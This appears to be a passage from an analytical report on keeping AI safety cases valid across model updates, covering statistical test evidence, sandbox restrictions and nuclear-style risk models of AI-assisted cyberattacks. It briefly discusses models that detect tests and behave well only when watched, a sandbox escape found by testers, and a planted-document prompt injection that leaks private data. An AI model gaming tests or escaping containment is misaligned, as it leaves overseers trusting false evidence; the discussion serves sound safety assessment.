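In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published the continuous-evolution pattern, a reusable argument for AI systems that change often. Its top claim is that a system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. The table shows how the pattern might apply to the coding assistant.

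| Part of the pattern | What the company would show |
|---|---|
| Versioned scope | Each claim names the model version, tools and limits that it covers |
| Change control | The update followed a set procedure, and staff can roll it back |
| Comparison | The new version does no worse than the old one on safety tests |
| Monitoring | The safety performance indicators stay within limits set in advance |
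| Dated evidence | Each result has a date and a link to the version tested, and a log records who approved the release |

The versioned scope makes clear which system the safety case covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also warns that this is unclear without a description of the model, scaffold and tools. Dates let a reviewer see that a test from March cannot have included a tool added in April, but they don't show whether the March result is still useful evidence.

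When a company rolls back an AI system, the old safety case applies again only if it has restored the old memory, settings and tools as well as the old model. If the new version has written false entries into the system's memory and the company restores only the model, the old version will read those entries.

Lee and colleagues ask for "no statistically significant degradation", but a company could meet this standard by running too few tests to detect a decline. Suppose the old assistant answered 10 of 200 harmful test requests and the new one answers 18. The rate has risen from 5 to 9 per cent, but two equally safe versions would differ by at least this much about 12 per cent of the time, so the change is not significant by the usual standard.

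Another of Lee and colleagues' patterns has a better rule. The owner decides beforehand how large an increase is acceptable, and the system passes only if the data show with enough confidence that the real increase is smaller. With a limit of two percentage points, the assistant would fail, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −1 to 9 points. The company should also compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, so that small increases cannot add up unnoticed.

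### A case study in government tenders

Lee and colleagues applied that other pattern in their case study of a government pilot. Two people normally score each bid for a public contract, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model received the bid and the scoring rules but was not trained on past decisions, because such training could have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

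A bid has no known correct score, so the researchers compared how often the two reviewers in a pair were inconsistent with each other. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rate was 3.0 per cent for two people and 2.8 per cent for a person with the model, both below the limit of 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the system alongside the existing process or as a partial replacement for it, and recommended continued monitoring.

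The result is weaker than this conclusion suggests. If the rates are shares of the 200 tenders, the difference between them is less than half a tender, and the 95 per cent interval around 2.8 per cent runs from about 1 to 6 per cent, which extends above the limit. The researchers also compared the limit with the 2.8 per cent rate itself, but under the pattern it should be compared with the difference between the two processes. Agreement between the model and the human reviewer also does not show that a score is right, since they would agree on wrong scores if both favoured long bids.

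The study also tested only whether a model could replace a person, not whether the safety case would still hold for a new version of GPT-4o. The continuous-evolution pattern therefore still needs a trial. Such work is rare. At most a tenth of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed connected claims to monitoring and decisions after release.

### Adding a tool that runs code

Suppose an earlier version of the coding assistant could only write code, which the engineers read and ran themselves. In its safety case, the company claimed that the assistant could not carry out a serious cyberattack. Following the cyber template, the company had described an attack on another computer in its network and chosen 40 hacking exercises to represent the skills needed. Working without any tools, the assistant solved two, which was below the company's limit of eight.

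The company now wants to add a tool that runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that the assistant can see the result and try again. The model, the filter and the users stay the same. Tracing the change through the safety case gives this list:

| Item in the safety case | Effect of the tool | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: the assistant only produces text | False | Recheck every claim that relied on it |
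| Assumption: an engineer reads all code before it runs | False | Replace it with limits that the sandbox enforces |
| Test: it solved 2 of 40 hacking exercises | The test conditions no longer match the product | Repeat the test with the tool |
| Claim: it cannot carry out a serious attack | In doubt | Wait for the new test |
| Claim: it does no damage in ordinary work | In doubt, because it can now delete files itself | Test it on ordinary tasks and on files with hostile instructions |
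| Claim: the filter stops most harmful requests | In doubt, because the filter has never screened the output of programs | Test the filter on code and output |
| Claim: it works only on test systems without customer data | In doubt | Inspect what the sandbox can reach |
| Claim: only the 200 engineers use it | No impact | Record the reason |

With the tool, the assistant solves 13 of the 40 exercises, which is over the limit, so the inability claim has failed. Kelly and McDermid suggest repairing an argument by weakening the requirement, restricting the context or finding more evidence. Raising the limit to 14 would fix the diagram but wouldn't make anyone safer, and more evidence is unlikely to reverse such a clear result.

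The company therefore restricts the context by cutting the sandbox off from the network and removing all passwords from it. It now claims that the assistant cannot reach anything worth attacking, whatever its abilities. Lee and colleagues distinguish claims that depend on the model's own limits, like the original one, from claims that depend on outside controls, like the new one. A more capable model may threaten the new claim less directly, provided that it cannot break out of the sandbox, but a network administrator who opens a connection for an unrelated reason could make the claim false.

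The repair leaves the assistant without a network connection, so it can't download the software packages it needs. The engineers therefore connect the sandbox to an internal package server. Testers then make 300 attempts to escape from the sandbox, and one succeeds through that server, which blocks the release. The company replaces the connection with a read-only copy of the packages and repeats the 300 attempts, and none succeeds. Based on this result, the success rate for attempts of this kind is probably below 1 per cent, but a cleverer attacker might do better.

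The company had set these conditions for release before it ran the tests:

- Every item in doubt has new evidence or a written reason why the tool does not affect it.
- The testers know of no way out of the sandbox.
- The share of harmful requests answered has risen by less than two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.
- Staff have practised switching the tool off and restoring the old version, including its memory.
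- A red team has tried to refute the new safety case, and a manager who is not responsible for the release date has approved it.

The third condition requires a large test. If each version is tested on 2,000 requests and the rates are 5.0 and 5.2 per cent, the interval for the increase runs from −1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and the update passes.

After the release, the company counts the assistant's blocked attempts to connect to other computers. A single attempt may only be a harmless download. If the count passes the threshold, the tool switches off and an alert goes to the owner of the claim that the assistant cannot reach anything worth attacking. The owner then has to find out whether the sandbox still contains the assistant and why the assistant keeps trying to connect.

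### Updates written by AI

A company that releases a new version every two weeks will be tempted to have an AI model draft the list of affected items and the revised safety case. Lee and colleagues cite several recent studies in which language models produced the parts of a safety case quickly, but without human review the results had problems with accuracy and traceable evidence. They recommend that AI write drafts and people validate them.

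This arrangement works only if people read the drafts. A reviewer who receives 60 fluent pages every fortnight may approve them out of habit. Showing reviewers only what has changed would help, as would having a named engineer write the reason for each "no impact" judgement. Kelly and McDermid's software similarly prompted the engineer to consider every possible effect of a change, but left the engineer to judge which effects were real.

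A company could also test its reviewers by planting errors in some drafts, such as citing a hacking test run before the tool existed, and removing the errors before release. If the reviewers find only four of ten planted errors, their approval of the other drafts is weak evidence that those drafts are correct.

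## How much earlier test evidence still counts after a change?

Test results from before a change support a claim about the new version only to the extent that the owner can argue the change made nothing worse. In a recent example about driverless cars, 1,000 clean results from before a change counted as much as about 120 from after it. No comparable figure seems to exist for AI models, and for some changes the old results may count for almost nothing.

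### What a clean set of tests proves

In the previous section, testers made 300 attempts to escape from the coding assistant's sandbox, and none succeeded. The company concluded that the success rate for such attempts was probably below 1 per cent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence:

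p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 300 attempts without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, 300 attempts would all succeed less than one time in twenty.

The limit falls slowly as the number of tests grows. To show that fewer than one in 100,000 of the assistant's answers are seriously harmful, the company would need about 300,000 clean tests.

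The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that p stays the same. An update breaks the last assumption. The 300 attempts measured the old version, and the formula doesn't connect the old version's p to the new version's. To connect them, someone has to judge how likely it is that the new version is as good as the old one.

### Two possible new versions

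Suppose the old assistant damages a file it should have left alone in one task out of 1,000. The company is 95 per cent sure that an update has not changed this rate. Otherwise, something has gone badly wrong and the new version damages a file in one task out of ten. The expected failure rate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006.

This is about six times the old rate, and most of it comes from the 5 per cent doubt. More tests of the old version would hardly help, because even if they proved that it never failed, the expected rate for the new version would still be 0.005.

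Strigini (2025) gives a more extreme example in workshop slides. If analysts are 90 per cent sure that the chance of a mishap per mission is 10⁻⁷, but it is 10⁻² if they are wrong, the expected chance is about 10⁻³. He suggests adding "backup claims" that would hold even if the main claim were wrong. If the analysts could show that the chance would be 10⁻⁴ at worst, the expected chance would fall to about 10⁻⁵. For the assistant, a backup copy of every file would serve a similar purpose.

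Testing the new version also reduces the doubt. If it completes 50 tasks without damaging a file, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that it is the bad version:

0.05 × 0.9⁵⁰ / (0.05 × 0.9⁵⁰ + 0.95 × 0.999⁵⁰) ≈ 0.0003.

The expected failure rate falls to about 0.00103, almost the old value. It falls this far only because the bad version fails so often. The table repeats the calculation for smaller regressions, each with the same initial probability of 5 per cent.

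| Failure rate of the bad version | Chance that it passes 50 tests | Its probability after 50 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reduce this to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.03% | 16 |
| 0.02 | 36% | 2.0% | 86 |
| 0.005 | 78% | 4.1% | 412 |

A small test set catches large regressions but misses small ones. If a bad version fails at a rate of 0.005, 50 clean tests lower the probability that the new version is bad only from 5 to 4.1 per cent, because a good version would pass them all only slightly more often. Yet at 10,000 tasks a day, this regression would damage 50 files a day instead of ten.

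### Reasoning from the worst case

In practice, nobody knows how often the bad version would fail. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability distribution over possible failure rates, such as the beta distribution that nuclear analysts use for pumps, and an assessor can rarely justify one for new software. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced an alternative now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, considers every distribution consistent with those beliefs, and uses the one that gives the worst result.

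If the only belief is 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.001, the worst distribution again has just two possibilities. The system fails at exactly 0.001 with probability 0.95, and otherwise at some higher rate z. After n clean tests, the expected failure rate is at most

[0.95 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.05 × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.95 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.05 × (1 − z)ⁿ],

where z takes whatever value makes the result largest.

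Before any tests, the worst z is 1, so the system fails every time, and the bound is about 0.051. After 50 clean tests, the worst z is about 0.021 and the bound is 0.0014. After 500, z is about 0.003 and the bound is 0.00104. After n clean tests, the worst case is a version that fails somewhat more often than once in n tasks, which is often enough to matter but still leaves it a fair chance of passing. No number of clean tests can lower the bound below 0.001, because the assessor has not claimed a failure rate lower than that.

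### Software thought to be better than its predecessor

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, extended this method to two systems. One of their examples is a nuclear plant that replaces its reactor shutdown software with a new version. The assessor has confidence 1 − α that the old system's failure probability is at most p, and confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues assume that the tests are independent and represent real use.

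Without any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability is at most

1 − (c − α)(1 − p),

provided that c is greater than α. The table shows this bound, and the bounds after clean tests, for p = 0.001 and α = 0.01.

| Clean tests of the new system | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0017 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
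| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The figures in the top row are so high because, in the worst case, a new system that is worse than the old one fails every time. Ten clean tests largely rule that out. After 1,000 clean tests, it hardly matters whether the assessor began 90 per cent confident or certain. This is encouraging for owners who can test each new version properly.

The bound again stops falling at 0.001, however long testing continues. To get below that, the assessor needs a stronger belief about the old system, such as a 50 per cent chance that it contains no faults. With that belief and c = 0.9, 10,000 clean tests lower the bound to 0.000037. An assessor might be able to defend such a belief for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but it would be hard to defend for a language model.

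Littlewood and colleagues also show that using the old system's estimated distribution as the starting point for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's average failure probability is about 0.001. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, this approach gives about 9 × 10⁻⁶, while the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high.

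The shortcut fails because the replacement for a bad system might be just enough of an improvement to pass 100,000 tests. The shortcut assumes that the replacement would be as bad as the old system, in which case the tests would almost certainly expose it.

The confidence c is the hardest input to justify. Bug fixes usually improve software, but they sometimes introduce new bugs. A more reliable component can also make a system worse if its specification was wrong. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified this confidence, although people in several industries rely on the idea informally.

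The same mathematics applies when the software stays the same and its surroundings change. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, failed after reusing an inertial platform from Ariane 4. The engineers had wrongly believed that the new rocket would place no greater demands on the platform.

### What old evidence is worth

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 avoids the problem by accepting a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that one could reasonably call this "too Draconian". A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record should still count as some evidence.

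Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much earlier evidence might count when a driverless car moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, since difficult situations make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. The assessor is also 80 per cent confident, for each season, that the car fails in at most one situation in 10,000.

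The tested claim is that the car fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 winter situations without a failure raises it to 89.9 per cent. The winter results count as much as about 120 summer tests, so each old result is worth roughly an eighth of a new one. This ratio depends on the assumed beliefs, and the benefit levels off as the number of winter results grows.

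Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues mention retraining a model as another change that puts old evidence in doubt. But their calculation keeps the car's software fixed, and they leave software changes to future work, so an AI developer can't apply the ratio of eight to one.

Too much old evidence can reduce confidence in the new system. In several of Salako and colleagues' examples, confidence peaked at around 500 million clean runs of the old system and then fell. The assessor allowed a 5 per cent chance that the new system was worse than the old one and, in the worst case, it was worse only if the old system was almost perfect. Each additional clean run made it more likely that the old system was almost perfect, and therefore that the new one was worse.

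This odd result mainly shows that the stated beliefs do not rule out a terrible successor to an excellent system. An assessor who has grounds to rule that out should say so. Without such grounds, a long clean record is not enough to rule it out.

### Confidence from safe operation

Companies also gather evidence by releasing a system on a small scale and expanding if nothing goes wrong. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), regulators who certify a new aircraft need only enough confidence for the first six months with a few aircraft, rather than evidence that covers its whole service life. That experience then helps to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

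Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how fast such an expansion can go. Their example is driverless cars, which by the 3/n rule would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no deadlier than the average American driver. They ask the more modest question of how much more operation the owner can expect to complete safely after a certain amount without a mishap.

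The answer depends on the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults and so will never cause a mishap. Bishop and colleagues make no assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, and take the worst case. For 95 per cent confidence in no further mishaps, they obtain:

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Required prior probability of no dangerous faults |
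|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

For operation far beyond the existing record, the owner needs almost as much confidence at the start as at the end, so the clean record adds very little. The method is more useful for small steps. In one example, an owner who accepts 90 per cent confidence can plan for three times the past operation. One test car runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. After these 13 car-months, the owner can plan for another 39, or a little over four months for the nine cars.

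An AI product can use up such an allowance much faster. The invented assistant handles about 300,000 requests a month from the company's engineers. If none of one month's requests causes a mishap and the company can plan for five times as many, the next 1.5 million requests are covered. The engineers would take five months to make that many, but the 100,000 customers considered earlier, at ten requests each per day, would take a day and a half. The customers' requests would also differ from the engineers', which breaks another of the method's assumptions.

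A 92 per cent chance of no dangerous faults is implausible for a large language model. Bishop and colleagues consider it possible only for very simple systems, such as a safety monitor that brakes for obstacles. For complex systems, they suggest assuming a very low failure rate instead of zero, which works as an approximation over short periods.

Their model assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. If the company updates the assistant every two weeks, it has to start counting again after each release or show convincingly that the update made nothing worse. In the basic version of the method, a single mishap also wipes out the confidence gained so far, because it proves that the system has a dangerous fault.

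### Margins and results from weaker models

A claim that a model can't do something can still hold after the model improves if the original result was far enough below the limit. Before the coding assistant had any tools, it solved two of 40 hacking exercises, and the company's limit was eight. The real margin may be much smaller than this fourfold gap, because a model that could solve 15 per cent of such exercises would still solve two or fewer about one time in twenty. The company can therefore say only that the true rate is probably below 15 per cent, against a limit of 20 per cent. An update that raises the success rate by a third could bring it to the limit.

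A larger test would give a more precise estimate, but the owner also needs to know how much risk the change could add. Raising the token limit alone can use up a large safety margin, as AISI's hacking tests showed.

If a model can complete an attack, a more capable successor probably can too, so the earlier result still counts as evidence of danger. If the earlier model fails, that is only weak evidence that a more capable successor would fail. When a stronger model has failed at a task under good test conditions, the company has reason to expect a weaker one to fail as well, but it should still check that the new model is weaker at the relevant skills and not just on average.

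Even this argument does not work for behaviour. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorised target better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. An owner also cannot assume that a small change is safe, because fine-tuning on harmless data has weakened some models' refusals. After retraining, an owner needs evidence from the retrained model itself to justify a value of c close to 1.

### Regression tests

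A regression test runs the old and new versions on the same prompts and compares the results for each prompt. This is better than comparing totals. In the compression experiment described earlier, Mistral-7B's total hardly changed when it was compressed to 4 bits, but an owner who relied on its old refusals without retesting would have been wrong about one in five of them.

Some answers may also change when the same version runs twice, so the owner should rerun the old version to see how many results change without an update.

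Using the same prompts for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. In the previous section's test of 2,000 requests, the 95 per cent interval for the increase in harmful answers ran from −1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, assuming different prompts for each version. Suppose instead that both versions received the same prompts, and that 42 answers changed from harmless to harmful and 38 from harmful to harmless. The interval would narrow to between −0.7 and 1.1 points without any extra tests.

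Over time, developers may adjust a model until it passes a familiar set of prompts. A regression test on those prompts is then poor evidence of how the model handles new requests, so the company also needs some prompts that nobody has used during development.

### When tests are not independent

Test writers often produce many prompts by varying a few ideas. If the 300 attempts to escape from the sandbox were 30 methods in ten wordings each, and the wording never affected the result, the company would have only 30 independent tests. The 3/n limit would be 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

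The wording usually matters somewhat. A rough correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions of each idea and r is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts count as about 55 independent ones, and the limit is about 5.5 per cent.

*AgentS4D* (2026) is a safety test for AI agents that work with files and office tools. Its cases come from 76 source tasks, and several cases can share a task. To calculate the uncertainty in the results, the researchers drew 5,000 random samples of 76 tasks, allowing repeats within each sample and keeping all the cases from each task together. Drawing individual cases instead would have treated related cases as separate evidence and could have made the results look more certain than they were.

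Conservative Bayesian inference can also be used when tests may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives bounds for this case from failure-free tests. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that if the earlier evidence is weak, further failure-free runs can eventually reduce confidence, because a very long run of successes may mean that the tests keep repeating one another.

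A model that can detect tests creates a more serious problem. If it behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it does this in 270 of the 300 attempts, only the other 30 provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the company probably will not know which 30 they are. A new version may also pass more tests than the old one only because it is better at detecting them.

In the two-possibility example, suppose the bad version fails one task in ten in real use but behaves exactly like the old version in tests. Both versions are then equally likely to pass, so 50 clean tests, or even 50,000, leave the probability of the bad version at 5 per cent and the expected failure rate at about 0.006. The company needs other evidence, such as samples of real work with nothing to mark them as tests, or records of what the model does after release.

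## Can AI risk be modelled and updated as a nuclear plant's is?

The nuclear approach carries over to AI only in part, and the record-keeping around a PRA carries over better than the calculations. Researchers have built models of AI risk on the nuclear pattern, and one group can turn a new AI model's test score into a revised estimate of yearly losses. But the estimates depend mostly on expert judgement, and the plausible values can span a factor of a hundred or more. That range is far too wide for setting deadlines the way a nuclear plant does when it uses its PRA to decide how long a pump may stay out of service.

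### A PRA for a whole AI system

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues offer a workbook for assessing general-purpose AI systems. They chose breadth over depth because they think current methods concentrate on a few familiar dangers and miss others.

Assessors first scan for hazards by working through a list of the system's characteristics in four categories: its capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could harm. For each characteristic, they imagine the highest level plausible for this system, hold the others fixed and ask what harm becomes possible. Harm can come from the system doing something too well or from its mistakes. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of characteristics. For example, a coding assistant's access to email and its skill at persuasion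 might each be fairly harmless alone but allow convincing fraud together.

For each serious hazard, the assessors write out a risk pathway, the chain of events from the characteristic to the harm. They can work forwards, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. In one example, an AI system adds outside documents to its reference library, and an attacker plants one containing hidden instructions. The system stores it, later retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, and forwards private data to a stranger.

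The assessors then give each pathway a severity from 1 (marginal) to 6 (a global catastrophe) and place its likelihood in a band of odds. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because an exact probability would suggest false precision about events that have never happened. If team members disagree, they compare their reasons and choose the highest estimate that still seems reasonable. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it could make scores hard to compare over time, since a score may rise just because a more cautious assessor joins.

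The workbook also has a log for the evidence and assumptions behind each pathway. If the coding assistant gains access to email, an analyst can look up the pathways whose assumptions ruled that out. The scores would reflect changes less well. If a likelihood band spans a factor of ten, a change could triple a risk's likelihood without moving it to the next band. The published workbook was an alpha version undergoing its first user tests.

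### Chaining the steps of a cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, take a narrower approach and attach numbers to it. Murray and several of the co-authors work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. The team modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, following a general method that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Each model has four factors:

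Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of an attack's steps, which come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The most detailed example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Without AI, a competent gang attacking a small or medium-sized company breaks in with probability 0.6, runs its own code with probability 0.5, gains administrator rights with probability 0.7, and so on through nine uncertain steps. The product is 6.4 per cent. With ten gangs, 200 attempts each per year and damage of about $0.8 million per success, the expected loss is $102 million a year.

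To add AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, with 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, with 40 real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts to estimate each factor, assuming attackers had an AI model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For ransomware, each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, making 50 estimates, each with a range. The experts answered, discussed their reasons and answered again, a procedure called a Delphi study.

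The work takes weeks or months. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part, and they covered only the ransomware model. For the other eight attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different experts. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware model for comparison.

This design is well suited to updating because the experts have already given estimates for AI models that do not exist yet. When a developer releases a new model, an analyst can run the two benchmarks on it and look up the matching estimates without asking the experts again.

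### What one new score changes

The table's first row is the published calculation without AI. The other rows replace only the probability of breaking in with the most likely values from the simulated experts.

| AI available to the gangs | Probability of breaking in | Attack succeeds | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 6.4% | $102 million |
| The best of October 2025 | 0.66 | 7.1% | $113 million |
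| A model that solves every benchmark task | 0.77 | 8.2% | $130 million |

A new BountyBench score would change more than the break-in step, because Murray and colleagues also use that benchmark to estimate the steps of running code and gaining administrator rights, the number of gangs and the number of attempts. Between the last two rows, the most likely number of gangs rises from 12 to 18, and the number of attempts per gang from 215 to 250. Multiplied together, all five changes roughly double the loss, whereas the change to the break-in step alone adds about 16 per cent.

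Murray and colleagues warn against simply multiplying most likely values in this way. Instead, a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies them. With 100,000 such draws from the simulated experts, they obtained these totals:

| AI available to the gangs | Most likely yearly loss | Range containing 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| The best of October 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
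| A model that solves every benchmark task | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million for gangs without AI comes from simple multiplication, so the two can't be compared.

The two ranges overlap almost entirely. The increase could still be more certain than either total, because some uncertainties, such as the number of gangs, affect both totals. Nuclear analysts trust comparisons more than absolute numbers for the same reason. But the simulated experts' comparisons were sometimes inconsistent, with less risk estimated from a model that could solve harder tasks, even though the researchers had told them it could also solve all the easier ones.

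In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of 2025. The simulated experts argued that the tools would hinder skilled attackers. The researchers found that the risk also fell because the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the original estimates. Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely $0.65 million but could be anywhere from $0.3 million to $2 million. Under the formula used for such quantities, (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6, the average is $0.82 million. With a range of $0.5 million to $0.8 million, the average drops to $0.65 million, although the most likely damage is unchanged. If all four factors fell by the same proportion, the expected loss would drop by about 60 per cent.

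The lookup also depends on the benchmarks. Once a model solves every task in a benchmark, its score cannot rise further, so the estimate no longer reflects progress. During 2025, the best Cybench score rose from about 20 per cent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 55 per cent, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The analyst must also choose a scaffold for the test, which can greatly affect the score, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

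### How far the experts disagree

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply, so if the number of gangs, the attempts and the damage were all 70 per cent lower, the expected loss would be about one thirty-seventh as large. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the loss were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

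The human experts also disagreed, most strongly about quantities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert's ranges widened with distance from the group's average, as they might if the expert were allowing for being wrong. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the starting value without AI and gave a figure three times lower.

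The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They think the models can help people set priorities, but even that requires care, since the ranking of the risks may partly reflect how a simulated expert draws its ranges.

Work in 2026 has mostly addressed the estimates. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) develops a way to evaluate panels of language models that stand in for experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 people from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each type of AI risk might be over five years. The sample is much larger than nine experts, but the study doesn't link the answers to test scores, so researchers would have to ask everyone again about a new model.

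*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says that SaferAI's method for biological weapons requires experts to reason about attacks that have not happened, whereas cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of incident records. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that too few people understand both AI development and the fields where harm could occur. Some were also wary of using language models in place of such people, because this approach is new and has not been empirically validated.

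### Parts and failure data

An engineer can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the results. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can yet do this with a neural network, and that retraining can change how it makes decisions. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing up the attack instead of the AI. Their components are steps such as breaking in or disabling backups, together with the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage. Experts estimate how AI changes each component. This is a reasonable solution for misuse, but it would work less well for an AI system that caused harm on its own initiative. SaferAI is using a more qualitative method for loss of control, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, its summary of the project.

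Nuclear PRAs have components that are hard to quantify too. Software doesn't wear out like a pump, and identical copies share the same faults, so a second copy gives little protection. Severe accidents are rare, so analysts have few records of how operators behave in them and must rely heavily on judgement. Analysts can also leave out an operator's action altogether, as happened at the plant with the two added diesel generators. These weaknesses affect parts of a nuclear PRA, while in an AI risk model expert judgement determines almost every number that the AI changes.

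Nuclear analysts can pool the test records of similar pumps. Data on ransomware attacks are harder to get, because criminals rarely publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks. Published figures for the average ransom payment in 2024 and early 2025 range from about $0.55 million to $2.73 million. In one survey, 56 per cent of victims paid and got their data back, while other sources put the share who pay at about 30 per cent. Data from several AI models would also be hard to pool, because each new version may behave differently.

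Supporters reply that the nuclear industry also has gaps in its data. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the NRC uses structured expert judgement, and predicts that AI risk models will depend on it less as evidence accumulates. Cybercrime also happens often enough, unlike core damage, for modellers to check an estimated total against reported figures. Murray and colleagues scaled up their estimate of ransoms to all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The comparison is a useful check on the model without AI, but it provides little evidence of how much AI adds.

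### Boundaries and shared causes

A nuclear PRA covers one plant, but an AI system has no such natural limit, because users can take it into new settings and attackers can invent new uses for it. Murray and colleagues kept their scenarios narrow to make the estimates more accurate, so their nine models do not add up to the total risk a developer would want to know before a release. Their method also has trouble with new kinds of attack, because if amateurs have never attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, for example, the starting frequency is zero and no multiplier can raise it.

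They suggest building more models and linking them, so that a model of criminals who sell stolen passwords could feed into the ransomware model. This would cover more, but it could not include an attack that nobody has imagined. Nuclear plants have boundary problems too, as the open-phase faults from the grid showed, but a plant's connections to the outside world change much more slowly.

Shared causes can lead to errors in both kinds of model. Murray and colleagues rightly ask for the probability of each step in the chain given that the previous one succeeded. But an expert may forget that condition and estimate each step for an average company. A company with poor defences against one step probably has poor defences against the others. If the ransomware figures are treated as averages over all companies, multiplying them gives a 6.4 per cent chance that an attack succeeds, assuming the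 steps are unrelated. With the same averages, half of the attacks would succeed if every company that failed to stop the hardest step also failed to stop all the others.

The four main factors can also influence one another. In a discussion below their summary, the project's researchers acknowledge that treating all the parameters as independent is a limitation. They could model the links mathematically, but the experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might do more harm than good. Nuclear analysts face a similar problem with common cause failures, though they can often trace these to something physical, such as a shared drain.

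### When the system reacts

Attackers and defenders respond to new risks, and an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. This differs from a pump in a nuclear plant, which behaves the same whether or not an engineer has calculated its failure rate.

In the ransomware example, the same test score is consistent with different losses, depending on how attackers and companies respond. Suppose AI raises the chance of breaking in from 0.60 to 0.77, which raises the expected loss from $102 million to $130 million. If the higher profits attracted proportionally more attacks, the loss would be about $166 million. If companies instead improved their defences and cut the attackers' chance of running code from 0.50 to 0.35, the loss would be about $91 million, less than before AI.

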